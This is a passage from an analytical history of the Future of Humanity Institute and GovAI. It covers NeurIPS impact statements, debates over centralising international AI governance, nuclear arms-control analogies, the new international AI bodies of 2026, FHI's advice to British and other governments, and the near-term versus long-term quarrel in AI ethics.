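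An earlier British experiment justified some of these doubts. A funding body asked nanoscience applicants to list the risks of their projects, including risks to society. Most listed small matters such as laboratory safety, none discussed future effects on society, and some later said they had felt "out of their depth". Prunkl and colleagues recommended clearer guidance, help from outside experts and prizes for good statements, but they were not sure the rule was worth keeping.

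The statements were mostly short. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected all 1,898 from the 2020 conference and found that they averaged 169 words. About 10 per cent of authors, and 25 per cent of those of theoretical work, in effect declined to write one. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail.

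Words such as "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and words such as "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues called this a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit or a harm without using such words. The time authors spent on their statements is more informative, and in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, a survey by Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), the great majority had spent less than two hours and nearly half less than one. Some supporters of the rule valued the thinking it prompted, but nobody measured whether it changed what researchers did.

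The ethics review had more force but covered very few papers. The organisers sent 13 papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. They rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021, which asked, among other things, whether authors had discussed possible harms. The organisers had considered a survey of authors and views from a workshop on broader impacts that GovAI had helped to organise. This is the best-documented link between GovAI and the statement requirement, although it concerns the requirement's replacement. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, note that the conference still encouraged statements about harm and could reject papers on ethical grounds.

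NeurIPS (2026) still makes the checklist compulsory but does not require a separate section on impacts. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for conferences on language technology, based its own checklist largely on the 2021 version. But an author can complete such a list without considering any harm. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical methods, answered "No" to the question of whether it discussed both positive and negative impacts. It explained that it had covered only the positive ones.

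## One international AI body or many

Technical standards and conference rules apply to companies and researchers, but governments also have disputes to settle among themselves, such as those over autonomous weapons. By 2020 many international organisations dealt with some part of AI, but none was in charge of it. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked whether a single organisation would do better. Cihon and Maas were affiliated with GovAI, and Kemp worked at CSER in Cambridge.

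Governments were already facing this choice. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The United States vetoed it at the G7 the next year, and the talks moved to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Cihon, Maas and Kemp had all called for specialised central agencies in a 2019 submission to a United Nations panel, but their 2020 paper was more cautious.

"Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?" (2020) defines centralisation as the degree to which one global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of issues. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while environmental policy is spread over hundreds of agreements. A *regime complex* is a network of three or more sets of international rules on one subject, with overlapping members and possible conflicts. The paper does not specify what a central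 AI body should cover, but suggests that it might deal only with the most dangerous uses, or only with computing hardware.

### Six considerations

The first argument for one body is that it could have more political power. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to chemicals called HFCs. HFCs are potent greenhouse gases, so the switch created a problem for the climate treaties. No institution had the authority to resolve the conflict, and governments took almost 30 years to agree to phase HFCs down. The WTO, by contrast, became so powerful that the negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. That power was not always useful, because the environmental treaties lost a good way of punishing countries that ignored them.

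One body should also be cheaper to take part in. Each environmental agreement, for example, has its own meetings, reports and staff, and poorer countries and charities cannot keep up with all of them. Separate AI bodies would also have to compete for the same few machine-learning experts.

However, central institutions are slow to build and hard to change. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. Talks that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. The comparison is a little unfair because the later talks also covered services and patents and created the WTO. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. Once a central body exists, it may resist reform, as the International Labour Organization did in the 1990s, and it gives lobbyists a single target. But Cihon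 and colleagues acknowledged that powerful interests can afford to send people to all the meetings of many separate bodies, so having many bodies is not a reliable defence against lobbying.

They also thought that many small bodies were unlikely to fail all at once. If five bodies each have an even chance of failing, independently of one another, the chance that all five fail is about 3 per cent. This is reassuring if any one of them could do the work of the rest. But if each deals with a different danger, one failure leaves a gap, and the chance of at least one failure is about 97 per cent.

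The fourth consideration is the choice between *breadth and depth*. Strict rules deter countries from joining, so rules that everyone will accept tend to be weak. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change limited its legal obligations so that an American president could join without Senate approval. This weakened the agreement for every other country, and the United States has since left it twice. Cihon and colleagues saw more promise in splitting a subject into several treaties, so that a powerful state could join some of them even if it refused the whole package.

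*Forum shopping* means taking an issue to whichever organisation is likely to give the preferred answer. It can harm or help. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from a UN trade body to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, and got their way despite protests from poorer countries. But campaigners against landmines also left a slow UN forum, which led to the 1997 treaty banning the weapons.

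*Coordination* also doesn't clearly favor either one body or many. A central body can stop its departments from contradicting each other, but separate bodies sometimes learn to work together without one. Many regional and sectoral trade agreements eventually merged into the WTO, though this took decades. Followers of the political economist Elinor Ostrom prefer "polycentric" arrangements, in which different groups try different policies and copy the ones that work.

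### A conditional answer

Two of the six considerations favour centralisation, two count against it, and two depend on how the body is designed. Cihon and colleagues did not say how much weight each deserves, so counting them does not show whether centralisation is better. They concluded that a central body could be worthwhile if it were adaptable, had real power and covered a manageable set of related issues. They warned that a bad design that nobody could later undo would be "a fate worse than fragmentation".

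They expected AI governance to stay fragmented for now and proposed a way to find out whether that was good enough. Researchers would track whether the bodies contradicted one another, whether they took steps to work together, and whether anyone filled gaps such as the lack of rules on AI in cyberwarfare. They would use methods including expert surveys and software that compares official documents.

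Their longer article that December, *Fragmentation and the Future*, drew on environmental, trade and security regimes and reached the same conclusion. It added a test case, the possible arrival of high-level machine intelligence, where the choice is hardest because lengthy negotiations might finish too late, while a body that governments set up quickly might be too weak to restrain anyone.

### How much a few cases can show

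Cihon and colleagues support most of their points with only one or two historical cases, which are good evidence that something can happen but poor evidence of how often it does. The HFC case, for example, proves that separate treaties can conflict. To learn whether they usually do, someone would have to examine many treaties that weren't chosen for their conflicts. Some of the cases also support more than one conclusion. Cihon and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol as a warning about fragmentation, but they also count work on the ozone layer among the successes of international cooperation, and that work succeeded under a specialised treaty in a very fragmented field.

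Cihon and colleagues rely on the WTO more than on any other example, using it as evidence that a central body can be powerful and keep policy consistent. Yet in December 2019, two months before they presented their paper, the WTO lost its ability to hear appeals because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. Governments have spent years looking for a fix, according to Trade β Blog's *WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026). The same blog's *Why a stronger WTO is needed* (2026) warns that world trade may break up into many small agreements if the organisation fades away.

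This weakens the case for centralisation, though it does not refute the paper, which had warned that central bodies can be brittle and that the WTO's strength might simply have reflected American power. If a central body is powerful only while its strongest member wants it to be, creating one for AI would not help when a leading country refuses to cooperate.

Other scholars have also complained about loose comparisons. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that people who proposed copying institutions from other fields had seldom examined closely whether the models suited AI. It also found that few analysts had treated AI governance as a regime complex, four years after Cihon and colleagues did so. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* favours distributed governance, partly because modern AI has so many uses. *Mapping global AI governance* finds that international organisations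 have taken up AI energetically, mostly by extending their existing work. That is some evidence for the self-organisation that Cihon and colleagues hoped for, though an organisation can add AI to its agenda without accomplishing much.

### Lessons from nuclear weapons

Maas had already studied one comparison, nuclear weapons, more closely in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), and drew three lessons from it. First, shared norms can slow the spread of a weapon even when many countries could build it. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Second, organised groups of experts can persuade governments to accept limits. Third, complicated military systems have accidents that nobody foresees, so a promise to keep a human in control is not enough. In 1979,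 for example, a training exercise appeared on live American warning screens as a large Soviet missile attack.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examined the most ambitious attempt to centralise control of a weapon, a 1946 proposal by an American committee that an international authority own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the committee's report relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, added penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while the United States still had its bombs, in return for only a promise that America would give them up later. Talks continued without success until the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949.

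Zaidi and Dafoe found that a dangerous technology can win wide support for radical schemes, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". A government may back a plan because it expects the other side to reject it and take the blame, so public endorsements are a poor guide to what governments would sign. According to a passage in BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, apparently from the same study, a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in world politics help radical ideas get a hearing. The passage adds that in 1946 everyone had seen what atomic bombs did to cities, whereas governments may have to act on a future technology before seeing any such demonstration.

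A weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, followed in 1957. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), on the blog Signore Galilei, concludes that limited and targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The agency's later history supports this, because its early weakness was not permanent. It gained stronger inspection powers in the 1990s, after inspectors discovered how much of Iraq's nuclear programme they had missed. However, partial measures did far more to stop new countries from getting the bomb than to restrain those that already had it, and the world's stock of warheads grew to about 70,000 by the mid-1980s. A similar AI agency might keep dangerous systems away from small states but do very little about a race between America and China.

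AI would also be harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. Bomb makers need rare materials and large, unusual factories, while anyone can copy a trained model. Advanced chips, which are easier to control than software, are the nearest equivalent to enriched uranium. But the American government owned the country's nuclear industry in 1946 and could offer to hand it over, whereas private companies own most of the chips and use them to serve more than a billion people. The same chip can also be used to train a dangerous model or to answer homework questions.

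### The international bodies of late 2026

Governments have created several new bodies since 2020, and none of them is in charge of the others:

| Body | Who takes part | What it does | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Assesses evidence | Preliminary report, July 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Holds discussions | First meeting, July 2026 |
| AI summits | Governments and companies | Issue voluntary declarations | Fourth summit, New Delhi, February 2026 |
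| Network of national institutes | Ten founding members, without China | Compares ways of testing models | New name, December 2025 |
| Council of Europe convention | Signatories include the US, UK and EU | Binds countries that ratify it | Opened for signature, September 2024 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 countries, including China and Russia | Plans to spread AI skills and technology | Chinese ratification, November 2026 |

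The UN panel resembles what Canada and France wanted in 2018, but it took eight years to arrive. It released its preliminary report on 1 July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's warning that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* compares the panel with those on climate and biodiversity, and argues that it will succeed only if it stays both scientifically credible and acceptable to governments. Even then, agreement about the facts would not oblige any government to act.

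Later that month more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on an international law blog, compares what the delegations said. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI policy to rest on human rights law, but the main bloc of developing countries, speaking together with China, did not mention human rights. Most delegations could agree on wider access to AI, but they offered very little on where governments should deal with threats to peace and security. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that views still differ even on what form institutions should take. The next meeting is in New York in May 2027, and its chairs must first try to get governments to agree on priorities.

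The first summit, held in Britain in 2023, focused on the dangers of advanced AI. The later ones, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, gave more attention to innovation and economic benefits. The network of institutes grew out of the Seoul summit and dropped "safety" from its name in 2025. Its members share technical work, but none can order another country's company to stop.

The Council of Europe convention is the only one of these efforts that puts binding rules on AI itself. According to Invezz's *US, Britain, and EU sign first international AI treaty for responsible development* (2024), 57 countries negotiated it, and it protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It needs five ratifications to come into force, including at least three from Council members. Its terms sacrifice depth for breadth, because countries need not apply it to national security and have some freedom in how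 they apply it to private companies.

China's organisation progressed fastest. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The 37 members listed in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* do not include the United States or any European Union country. On 6 November, China became the first of what were by then 38 members to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and the body is not yet fully operating. It will have a council to make decisions and a secretariat to carry them out. Its priorities are training, technology projects and support for the United Nations, and do not include limiting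 what developers may build.

### How the predictions have fared

Cihon and colleagues were right that fragmentation would persist, though this was a safe prediction. *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, says any alternative may be a long way off. Cihon and colleagues were also right to worry about the burden of taking part. A small country that wanted to be heard in July 2026 had to send people to Geneva on the 6th and to Shanghai on the 16th. A choice of forums is of little use to a government that can barely staff one. Schoemaker (2026), in *The Politics of Inevitability*, argues that competition between American, Chinese and UN models leaves weaker states with less freedom.

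The prediction about slowness needs a correction, because slowness seems to come mainly from demanding real sacrifices from countries that disagree, and a treaty outside any central body would have the same difficulty. China went from proposal to signing ceremony in a year, much faster than the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol or of the trade round that began in 1986, because it asked very little of its partners and did not wait for its rivals.

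The Bennett School (2026) in Cambridge has done something close to the monitoring that Cihon and colleagues recommended. Its researchers analysed 1,041 policy documents from major international bodies over a decade. They found different approaches but shared priorities, though they had reason to expect a split along geopolitical lines. This is encouraging about the risk of open conflict between the bodies, but it is weaker evidence about the gaps, because nine organisations can all endorse safety in their documents and still leave every difficult decision to someone else.

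Some of the coordination is deliberate. The UN panel must present its findings at each Dialogue, and China's organisation promises to support the UN. But gaps remain, because no international body can inspect a leading developer or stop it from training a model. The small groups lack these powers as well as the universal ones, so the difficulty of getting everyone to agree cannot be the whole explanation. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Most of the leading developers are American, and even a better-designed global body would have no authority over them while the United States holds this position.

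## Advice to governments before 2021

FHI's researchers advised governments directly. Official records show fairly reliably who spoke to a committee and whom it quoted, but they seldom show why a minister made a decision. The best test of influence is therefore usually to compare what the researchers asked for with what happened next.

| Date | Audience | Adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Britain's chief scientific adviser | Beckstead and Ord, in a chapter of his annual report |
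| October 2015 | Diplomats at the United Nations | Bostrom |
| May 2016 | House of Commons committee | Cotton-Barratt |
| July 2017 | Two informal groups of British parliamentarians | Bostrom |
| Autumn 2017 | House of Lords committee | Bostrom |
| 2018 | European Parliament subcommittee | Dafoe |
| June 2019 | US commission on China | Ding |
| 2019 | US standards agency | GovAI and three partners |
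| 2020 | European Commission | GovAI |
| December 2020 | Readers of a UN development report | Ord |

The length of the British list depends on who counts as FHI staff. Sandberg names eight people from the institute who presented to Parliament, but gives no dates or subjects, and some of them worked on biosecurity. He includes Michael Osborne, but the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) for 28 June lists him only as an Oxford professor of machine learning. Osborne and a colleague had also sent the committee research suggesting that 35 per cent of British jobs were at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years, according to the Oxford Martin School (2016).

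### The Commons inquiry of 2016

The Commons committee began its inquiry into robotics and AI after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. It received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses. Owen Cotton-Barratt appeared for FHI on 24 May 2016, alongside Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns against harmful weapons.

Cotton-Barratt told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the average expert thought human-level AI as likely as not by some date between 2040 and 2050, with perhaps a 10 per cent chance in the 2020s (*Oral evidence*, 2016). When the chair asked what legislators should do immediately, he said it was too early for definitive answers to many of the long-term questions and that legislators should not try to write them.

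Cotton-Barratt advised governments to ask whether the rules they were already making would still work if AI systems became radically more capable, because early arrangements tend to stick. This proved to be good advice when the European Union found that chatbots did not fit its draft law. He also wanted more research on making AI systems' decisions understandable and keeping their actions in line with human interests, and he suggested that systems should consult a person before carrying out important plans.

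He had much less advice to offer on institutions. When asked who should write the rules on patients' data, he said he did not know enough about how to reach good conclusions on governance. When asked whether AI needed its own ethics council, he thought a planned council on data science was probably enough for now.

FHI was bolder in its written evidence, which it submitted jointly with CSER, the Future of Life Institute and the Global Priorities Project, a policy group that FHI helped to run. The four groups called for a "Warnock-style" commission. The philosopher Mary Warnock had led a British inquiry into the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s, which led to a law and a regulator for fertility treatment.

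### What the committee took from the evidence

In October 2016, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's report *Robotics and artificial intelligence* recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. The commission would set out principles for AI, encourage public discussion and advise the government on regulation, including any limits needed on AI's "progression". The committee thought it was too soon for rules covering the whole field.

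In its account of the report, the Future of Humanity Institute linked this recommendation to Cotton-Barratt's testimony. The committee cited the joint submission as one source of the idea, but the group Future Advocacy had also asked for a Warnock-style commission, and the innovation foundation Nesta wanted a "Machine Intelligence Commission" with powers like those of the former Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution. The Royal Commission was a permanent body, whereas Warnock's inquiry disbanded after reporting, so the committee's standing commission was closer to Nesta's model than to FHI's. The recommendation also went further than Cotton-Barratt had when MPs asked him about an AI ethics council.

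His clearest influence on the report was its praise for British research in his own field. He had told MPs that Britain was "world-leading" in research on the long-term effects of AI and had "the intellectual leadership", citing FHI and CSER among his evidence. The committee repeated both phrases in support of its recommendation, and its summary described Britain as well placed to give "global intellectual leadership". MPs may have found this useful because it presented a concern about distant dangers as a national advantage.

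Counting the committee's mentions of FHI is an unreliable way to measure how much of the institute's work reached MPs. The committee quoted Cotton-Barratt as saying that nobody really knew how DeepMind's AlphaGo program had beaten the best human Go player, but the transcript shows that he was repeating what a witness on the previous panel had said. The committee also described work by DeepMind and Oxford academics on a "kill switch" for AI, citing a BBC story. It did not mention FHI, although FHI's Armstrong had co-written the paper.

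The government replied on 16 January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page. Three days later the British Academy (2017) welcomed the government's signal that it would draw on expertise to find the best principles and regulation. The government never set up the commission that MPs had recommended, but in November 2017 it announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which did some of the same advisory work from inside a ministry. By then the Royal Society and the British Academy had also recommended a new body to oversee the use of data, so FHI was at most one of many advocates of something similar.

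### Bostrom and the Lords

Bostrom spoke at Westminster at least twice in 2017. On 19 July he addressed a joint meeting of two all-party parliamentary groups, which are informal clubs of MPs and peers with no official powers. According to the APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*, the subject was how to make AI safe for humans, and the other speakers included Edward Felten, a former deputy chief technology officer at the White House, and the AI researcher Joanna Bryson. Bryson (2018) recalled an occasion in Parliament when Bostrom spoke after her, and listed two points in his talk that she would have corrected if she had spoken second.

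The House of Lords appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to study the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. Its remit, set out in its *Call for evidence* (2017), was broad enough to include existential risk. Bostrom and two computer scientists, Wendy Hall and Michael Wooldridge, answered the committee's first eight questions at its opening session, according to its *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*.

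Bostrom does not seem to have used his appearance before the Lords to warn about catastrophe. The Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, wanted the Lords to take his ideas about existential risk more seriously, but conceded in their defence that he had not discussed the risks with them in person. FHI's written evidence did explain its long-term safety concerns and offer help with policy, and the think tank urged the Lords to accept the offer. If FHI wanted the Lords to act on those concerns, it was strange to leave them to the written evidence, which is easier to overlook than a witness in the room.

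The Lords published their report in April 2018 and the government replied in June, according to the UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Wired-Gov's *Government’s response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* summarises the ministers' position: transparency mattered, but too much emphasis on it could deter development and would be prohibitively difficult for some systems, such as those based on deep learning. In FHI's earlier advice to the Commons, Cotton-Barratt had called for a push towards "meaningful transparency", including tools to interpret a system's decisions for people who could not follow the details, and had instead given this difficulty as a reason to fund more research.

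Sandberg writes that several junior FHI researchers also went on secondment to government to advise on technology policy, but he doesn't say who they were, which departments took them or when. He mentions them alongside events of 2020 and 2021, so some may have gone after GovAI left Oxford. Because officials draft the options that ministers choose between, secondments could easily have influenced policy more than any testimony, but they leave almost no public record.

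### At the United Nations

On 7 October 2015, Bostrom was one of the speakers at a side event during the 70th session of the United Nations General Assembly. Georgia's mission to the UN and UNICRI, the UN's research institute on crime and justice, organised it. His audience was interested diplomats, who had no decision to make. Sandberg overstates the occasion by describing it as an invitation to address the General Assembly. UNICRI later opened a centre for AI and robotics in The Hague, but the talk can hardly have created its interest in AI, because it had already chosen AI as a subject for the event.

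Ord contributed a six-page piece on existential risks to humanity to the *Human Development Report 2020*, which the UN Development Programme sends to governments around the world. The editors had decided that the subject belonged in a report about development, a stronger sign of interest than an invitation to speak. But the piece covered existential risk as a whole, and a signed contribution does not commit the UN to anything.

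FHI's best-known successes of this kind came slightly later. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord's book *The Precipice* to the UN General Assembly in September 2021. Sandberg acknowledges that the pandemic had by then made global risks much easier to discuss.

Finland's foreign ministry was a partner in one earlier project, organising a workshop with the Global Priorities Project. FHI joined the workshop, which led to a 2017 report on diplomacy and existential risk that covered far more than AI.

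### Brussels and Washington

Dafoe spoke at a hearing of the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence in 2018, according to GovAI. That year Brundage wrote an essay for *Should we fear artificial intelligence?*, a collection for the parliament's Scientific Foresight Unit. He argued for "conditional optimism", the view that AI could do enormous good if people managed its technical, ethical and political problems. The EU's main AI law, the AI Act, exempts military uses, so its contents are not evidence of whether the security hearing had any effect.

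GovAI's 2020 submission to the European Commission relates more directly to that law. In February 2020 the Commission had published a White Paper proposing an "ecosystem of trust", in which developers of high-risk AI would have to meet legal requirements. Stefan Torges, Markus Anderljung and the GovAI team focused on this part of the plan and on related international efforts. They believed that the measures could reduce the risks to "the safety and rights of Europeans".

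The Commission proposed its law in April 2021, and the draft included requirements for high-risk systems. But the Commission had announced that it intended to include them before GovAI responded to the consultation, which received more than 1,200 responses. GovAI's support may have helped officials who already wanted such a law. Showing that GovAI changed the law would require more specific evidence, such as a provision that appeared in its response and in the draft but not in the White Paper.

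In June 2019, Ding and Helen Toner testified in Washington about AI in China to the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission. Ding had found China well behind America in most of what AI development requires. GovAI reported that they had testified "to the US Congress", but the commission is an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, and its members are outside experts chosen by congressional leaders. It holds hearings and sends recommendations to Congress, which can ignore them.

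In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on how the government should take part in setting AI standards. GovAI, mainly Cihon, led a joint reply with the Future of Life Institute and research centres at Berkeley and Cambridge. NIST's plan, published that August, called for research on how to make AI trustworthy and for work with other countries. Both aims fit Cihon's general case for international standards, but they were also popular, and a standards agency would probably have adopted them anyway.

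GovAI's researchers also met policymakers in less formal settings. Bostrom attended President Macron's Tech for Good summit in 2018 and the World Government Summit in Dubai, and Ding lectured to Washington policy circles at Georgetown University. In January 2020 GovAI hosted a workshop on AI and international stability with the Center for a New American Security. Such meetings give researchers contacts, which Dafoe valued more than their findings, but an invitation is not evidence that the host took any advice.

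### Whether FHI was too cautious

FHI was deliberately cautious when advising legislators. In its summary of Cotton-Barratt's evidence, it favoured broad principles over narrow recommendations so that rules could adapt to new developments. Cotton-Barratt also said that governments should not assume AI had a clear upper limit. Two years later, GovAI's Leung was just as cautious.

Cotton-Barratt's remark that early arrangements tend to stick is an argument both for and against this caution. If they do stick, a bad rule may last for decades, but the people who help to write the early rules also have far more influence than those who arrive later with better ideas. The MPs were worried about delay. They wrote in their report that policymakers tend to examine new technologies too late to do much about them, and they hoped their own inquiry was "soon enough to be productive and late enough to be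 relevant".

Moyes gave evidence at the same session and was not cautious at all. He wanted a person to specify the target of every attack, and he called for new international law on autonomous weapons and British support for talks in Geneva. The committee set out his case at length but did not endorse a ban, and the government went on saying that existing humanitarian law was enough. His precise demands did not persuade ministers, so FHI would not necessarily have achieved more in 2016 by asking for more.

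FHI could have given governments more specific advice without forecasting when human-level AI would arrive. Cotton-Barratt asked the government to support more work on AI's eventual impacts, a request so general that ministers could ignore it without having to refuse. He might have named a sum for safety research, or proposed a test that a government could apply to any new rule to see whether it would still work after a big advance in AI.

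There is some truth, for 2016, in another complaint, that FHI pressed too narrow a set of concerns. MPs relied on people from Microsoft and the University of Nottingham, among others, when they considered bias in AI systems, one of the main ethical issues in the committee's report. Cotton-Barratt did discuss medical privacy when asked, and he accepted that governments could use AI to police what people say, though he was "not too concerned" about that in Britain. By 2020 GovAI was writing to the European Commission about Europeans' rights as well as their safety. The Entrepreneurs Network made nearly the opposite complaint, that the Lords had heard too little about the danger FHI cared about most.

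## How political scientists and AI ethicists received the work

Journal reviewers were a harder audience for FHI than committees and conference guests, because they had no reason to share its view of the future. GovAI listed 17 reports and academic publications for 2020. Four were published or forthcoming in political science journals, and only one of those dealt with AI.

### Political science

Of the four articles, only Ding and Dafoe's "The Logic of Strategic Assets", in *Security Studies*, discussed AI, which it used as one application of a general theory. "The Suffragist Peace", on women's votes and war, appeared in *International Organization*, the best-known of the four journals. The other two articles were about threats between states, and one tested how Americans would react to an imaginary dispute with China.

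In 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe's article on the offence-defence balance appeared in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, but a specialist with no interest in AI could have used its models of invasions and software flaws. The same year, Maas, a GovAI affiliate, published his lessons from nuclear arms control in *Contemporary Security Policy*. Political science journals seem to have published GovAI's work on AI mainly when it addressed a question political scientists were already studying.

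GovAI listed six of the 17 publications as papers for the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which two computing associations run. The institute itself released the research agenda, Ding's study of China and Cihon's study of standards as reports. Dafoe posted his theory of impact on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers already thought the subject important. It won a prize there and got more votes than any other post that month.

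FHI's use of reports and opinion articles was partly a matter of taste. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the philosophy faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Reports and opinion articles also come out faster, which matters when a government is about to make a decision. But they miss out on peer review, and a reviewer would probably have caught the weak satellite evidence in Leung and colleagues' article on export controls.

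The most easily traced later uses of the work are by people working on AI policy, such as the modellers who added a windfall clause to FHI's race model. GovAI may have changed political science more by recruiting political scientists than through its papers. Robert Trager, an expert on diplomacy, was a visiting researcher there in 2020 and a co-author of "The Suffragist Peace". In 2022 he and Stafford published their model of when rivals in a technology race can strike a bargain.

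### The quarrel over near-term and long-term problems

AI ethicists mostly study the systems people already use, and ask whether they are fair, who answers for their mistakes and how they affect privacy. Some thought FHI's focus on future AI was doing damage. Kate Crawford wrote in the *New York Times* in 2016 that fears about superintelligence were "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". A program that sends police back to the neighbourhoods where they have always made the most arrests harms people now, and a theory of superintelligence does not help them. Some defenders of research on future AI replied that the future dangers were so large that present ones hardly counted.

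Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the two labels mixed up several separate differences. Carina Prunkl worked at FHI and Jess Whittlestone at Cambridge. They identified four:

- *Capabilities:* whether to study today's AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- *Impacts:* whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future.
- *Certainty:* whether to study problems that people understand fairly well or more speculative ones.
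- *Extremity:* whether to study harms of every size or give priority to the very largest.

All four are matters of degree, and they can vary independently. A hiring program that companies use today, for example, is a present capability that might have a distant impact by entrenching inequality for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed the AI Now Institute in New York firmly among those studying the immediate effects of current systems. They thought GovAI mostly studied the distant effects of systems ranging from current to very advanced, which describes its papers better than "long-term" does.

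The labels had also led people to misunderstand what they disagreed about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey of experts, few of whom expected superintelligence soon, as evidence against Bostrom. Dafoe and the AI researcher Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two sides actually disagreed about how important and practical it was to work on the problem already. The AI researcher Andrew Ng doubted that it was practical, and compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

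The Montreal AI Ethics Institute welcomed their paper, calling it "much needed" in its *Research summary* (2020), and described the near-term/long-term divide as artificial in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*. Others wanted more work on the years in between. The Trust & Technology Initiative's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* proposed looking 5 to 15 years ahead, when current trends still offer some guidance but the effects are not yet too entrenched to change.

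The four distinctions help explain the quarrel but do less to settle it. A foundation with £1 million to give still has to choose what to fund, and a person can accept all four and still think that people who are suffering now come first. Prunkl and Whittlestone recognised that some of the disagreement was moral. They praised Dafoe for stating in his agenda that he was concentrating on extreme risks, but said he could have explained his reasons more fully.

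### Whether safety crowded out ethics

Publication counts give some evidence on whether one subject takes attention from another. *Whose Safety?* (2026) tracked papers at leading AI and ethics conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of all accepted papers. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period, but their share stayed between 5 and 7 per cent.

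That counts against the simplest version of the distraction charge, though nobody knows how fast ethics research would have grown without the boom in safety. Paper counts are also a poor measure of funding, news coverage or ministers' time. The evidence better supports a weaker version of the charge, that the boom brought very little new work on racial harm. Papers on race grew only in step with ethics as a whole, from 17 to 69, and the four machine-learning conferences where most safety research appears had just 30 of them among 3,307 safety and ethics papers. But the boom came mainly after 2023, when GovAI had already left Oxford and chatbots had made AI famous, so FHI's papers can explain only part of it.

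Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the divide between the two fields using 6,442 papers from 12 conferences. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields. However, they also classed 51 per cent of researchers with at least two papers as "mixed" because their papers contained key terms from both fields, so more people may work across the two than the collaboration figure suggests.

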